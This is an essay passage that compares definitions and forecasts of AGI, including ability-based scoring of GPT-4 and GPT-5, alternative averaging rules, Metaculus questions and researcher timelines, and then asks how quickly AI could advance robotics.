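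A newer framework from Google DeepMind, which shares several authors with the one by Morris and colleagues, takes a middle position. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties and include motor control in one of them, "generation", alongside writing and speech. They leave out the details of touch, smell and temperature because they think it is unclear how important these senses are for intelligent behaviour.

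In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and nobody had the evidence about jobs that the economic family required. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute. But it is hard to dispute the observation that such definitions describe different things.

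### A score built from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed of the definitions that leave out bodily skill. By its definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score.

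| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

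Long-term memory storage includes recalling the name of someone introduced yesterday, or the plot of a film seen last weekend. Both models scored zero because they did not retain what they learned from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. They don't give credit for workarounds they call "capability contortions", such as pasting a long record into the prompt.

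"A Definition of AGI" leaves out motor skill and touch because it is meant to measure "the capabilities of the mind rather than the quality of its actuators". But control is surely a capability of the mind, and it explains most of the difference in skill when the bodies are similar. A surgeon and a first-year medical student have much the same hands, and in Butter-Bench people did far better than the models with the same wheeled robot. The definition does come close to testing movement in places. One sample question asks which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but doesn't require the physical action. Marcus co-wrote the paper, although he had proposed the kitchen test.

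In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's successors would score higher in some areas. The test of on-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI tests, which the best models now solve almost perfectly. A model with full marks in everything except memory storage would score 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would still be severely limited.

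### How the averaging rule changes the result

The 57% is an ordinary average, so strength in mathematics makes up for weakness in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence needs adequate ability in every area, and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores for the separate abilities, and *p* determines how far a high score can make up for a low one. Suppose a system has only two abilities and scores 100 on one and 25 on the other.

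| *p* | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary (arithmetic) mean | 62.5 |
| 0 (as a limit) | geometric mean | 50 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 40 |

A system that scored 62.5 on both would get 62.5 in every row. Fourati's coherence measure averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Both models score 0% by this rule, but Fourati's table gives 16% for GPT-5 because the calculation replaces zero with a tiny positive number. If that number were a million times smaller, the 16% would become about 4%.

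How the abilities are divided matters just as much. Older versions of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory treated memory storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20 out of 100 for memory, and its geometric mean over the nine abilities would be about 54%. The ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 61%.

Fourati supports the coherence measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% on it is close to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. The match was probably a coincidence. A model with perfect marks on nine abilities and zero for memory storage would get only about 38% on the coherence measure, yet forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score of 2026 to be about 96%. The two measures can't both track general intelligence unless the models have also acquired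 long-term memory.

Strict rules also give absurd results for people. Someone blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, so the geometric mean would put their general intelligence at zero. It is reasonable to think that lacking one ability can severely limit a system, and this is probably true of memory in a machine that has to work for weeks on one project. But whether it is true depends on the ability and the task, and no averaging rule can determine that.

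### Using tests designed for people

Passing a short psychological test, like passing a law exam, is weaker evidence about a machine's abilities than about a person's. One of the working-memory tasks in *A Definition of AGI* requires holding a list of numbers in mind and reversing it. A person who can do this can probably also follow a complicated sentence, but a beginner could write a computer program that reverses the list and can't follow sentences at all.

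Speed is an awkward category for a different reason, which is that faster chips could raise the score without any change to the model. GPT-5 gets 3% out of a possible 10% for speed, partly because the tests include reaction times and moving a mouse pointer. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and suggest measuring it separately. This seems better, although the cause of a late response matters little when catching a ball or driving a car.

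The battery also lacks a human baseline. A score of 100% represents an adult who has mastered everything in it, which few real adults have, so 57% does not mean 57% of a typical person's ability. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and reporting the share of the sample that the system beats on each faculty.

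On their account, a system that falls below the median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness. By that standard, most people have one. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten (½ to the tenth power). People's abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share must be higher, though still a minority.

Another objection is that the categories are based on how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. Burnell and colleagues mention abilities that people lack, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it. They also count the tools built into a system as part of it. By that rule, a model that saved a note and read it back the next day would have long-term memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a contortion. People can't use a diary in a memory test, although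 we wouldn't say that a colleague who relied on one had amnesia.

### The two Metaculus questions

Two of the most quoted forecasts of AGI come from Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions. To count as AGI in either forecast, a single system has to meet all four criteria.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
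| Knowledge or mathematics | the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, read from images of the pages | 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average |
| Language or programming | 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns | 90% on interview-level programming problems |
| Action | exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assembling a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |
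| Median forecast, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Both questions were still open in late October 2026. Their medians are just over three years apart, but the model car can't explain the whole gap, because the second question also has a much harder Turing test. The Metaculus rules require only one successful demonstration of the car assembly, so a robot that failed nine times and succeeded on the tenth would qualify. If assembly took 200 steps, a robot that got each step right 99% of the time would finish about one car in seven or eight, and one that got each right 95% of the time would finish about one in 28,000. The car therefore tests precise handling, but a robot could pass long before it was reliable enough for home use.

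The weak question also requires more than mental skill. Its Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, unlike *Pokémon FireRed*, doesn't wait for the player, who has to time jumps over moving obstacles. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that only this game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation, GPT-3 with the pronouns and GPT-4 with the SAT. Those are three different systems, but a newer model could presumably do all three tasks.

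The forecast for the weak question has moved later while the models have improved. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026. By September 2025 the median on Metaculus was April 2027, and a year later it was September 2027. Part of the reason may be that few people have a reason to test a model on a 1984 video game. The rules also require the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than that. The median may therefore reflect when forecasters expect someone to meet the question's formal conditions, rather than when they expect machines to reach a certain level of intelligence.

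On another Metaculus question, the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from different groups of forecasters can't strictly be added, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, the order makes sense if many forecasters expect a machine to surpass human thinking before one can assemble a model car.

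### What Patel and Erdil are forecasting

Some forecasts of AGI are about what companies will claim rather than what AI will be able to do. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the journalist Kevin Roose expected at least one company to claim it had created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Greg Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra arguably fulfilled that prediction, regardless of Astra's abilities.

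Two forecasts from November 2026 are hard to compare by date because they predict different milestones. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but progress in mathematics largely changed that view. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

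The years 2030 and 2040 therefore refer to different events. Full automation, taken literally, includes plumbing and nursing, and it requires enough robots to do the work. Patel's "every field" is less clear. Surgeons and violin makers are experts, but if Patel meant their knowledge and not their manual skill, the forecast requires no robots. Patel and Erdil do disagree about how soon AI will surpass experts, but by less than ten years. Someone who thought it more likely than not by the end of 2030 could easily put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 30% or 40%, compared with Erdil's 20%.

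| Forecast | Event | Bodily skill needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak | four tests | timing in a video game | 2027 (median) |
| Metaculus, general | four tests | assembling one model car | 2030 (median) |
| Patel | AI equals the best experts in every field | unclear | by 2030 |
| Erdil | full automation | nearly all | 2040 (median) |
| Survey of AI researchers | unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | nearly all | 2047 (median) |
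| Same survey | full automation of labour | nearly all | 2116 (median) |

Aguilera Briones cites the last two dates, which come from a survey that researchers answered in 2023, before most of the recent progress. Bodily skill can't explain the 69-year gap between them, because both events require it. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. The researchers were apparently responding to the wording, and a gap of a few years between two other forecasts could easily have the same cause.

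### Whether AI researchers could solve robotics quickly

If AI equals the best human researchers by 2028, it might solve robotics within another year or two, in which case it would hardly matter whether a definition of "human level" included bodily skill. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes two tests that support this. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, could not get a four-legged robot to do a set of tasks. People using the model were about twice as effective as people without it, and took 181 minutes to finish the set. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, did every task but one in under ten minutes.

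That is roughly a nineteenfold speed gain within nine months, from a general model. But the model was using a robot that already worked, and the task it failed, repositioning a ball, requires controlled contact with a moving object. Programming a robot is the part of robotics most like the work these models already do well.

If AI speeds up only some parts of a project, the other parts limit how much time it can save. Suppose people would need ten years to develop a general household robot, spending six years on ideas, software and analysis, and four on recording data, building hardware and running trials. AI that did the first part twenty times faster would cut those six years to about four months, but the whole project would still take more than four years. Speeding up the first part a thousand times instead would save only a few more months.

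The shortage of data is probably the easiest physical limit to reduce, because companies can record many people at once and general models like GPT-6.2 Astra already need fewer demonstrations. Simulation can replace some recordings, but it is less useful for wet cloth or a stiff zip, where small errors in the simulated friction can ruin a movement that looked right.

Hardware development is harder to speed up. Wang and Sun list the lack of senses beyond vision and language among the main obstacles to more general robots, and a model can't learn from a touch sensor that the robot doesn't have. An AI could design a better hand quickly, but someone has to build it, use it until it breaks, and then build the next one. One good hand might be enough for the Metaculus question. Full automation needs factories that can make millions of them, and those factories take years to build even after the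 design is finished.

The amount of physical testing needed depends on how rare failures must be. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a robot fails at a five-minute chore less than once in 400 attempts therefore takes 1,200 trials without a failure, or 100 hours, which 100 robots could complete in one hour. Showing that it injures someone less than once in a million attempts takes 3 million trials without an injury, or 250,000 hours, and 100 robots running day and night would need more than three months. A substantial change to the model would mean starting the count again. A simulator could replace many of the trials, but only after enough real trials had shown that the robot fails in the same situations in simulation as in the real world.
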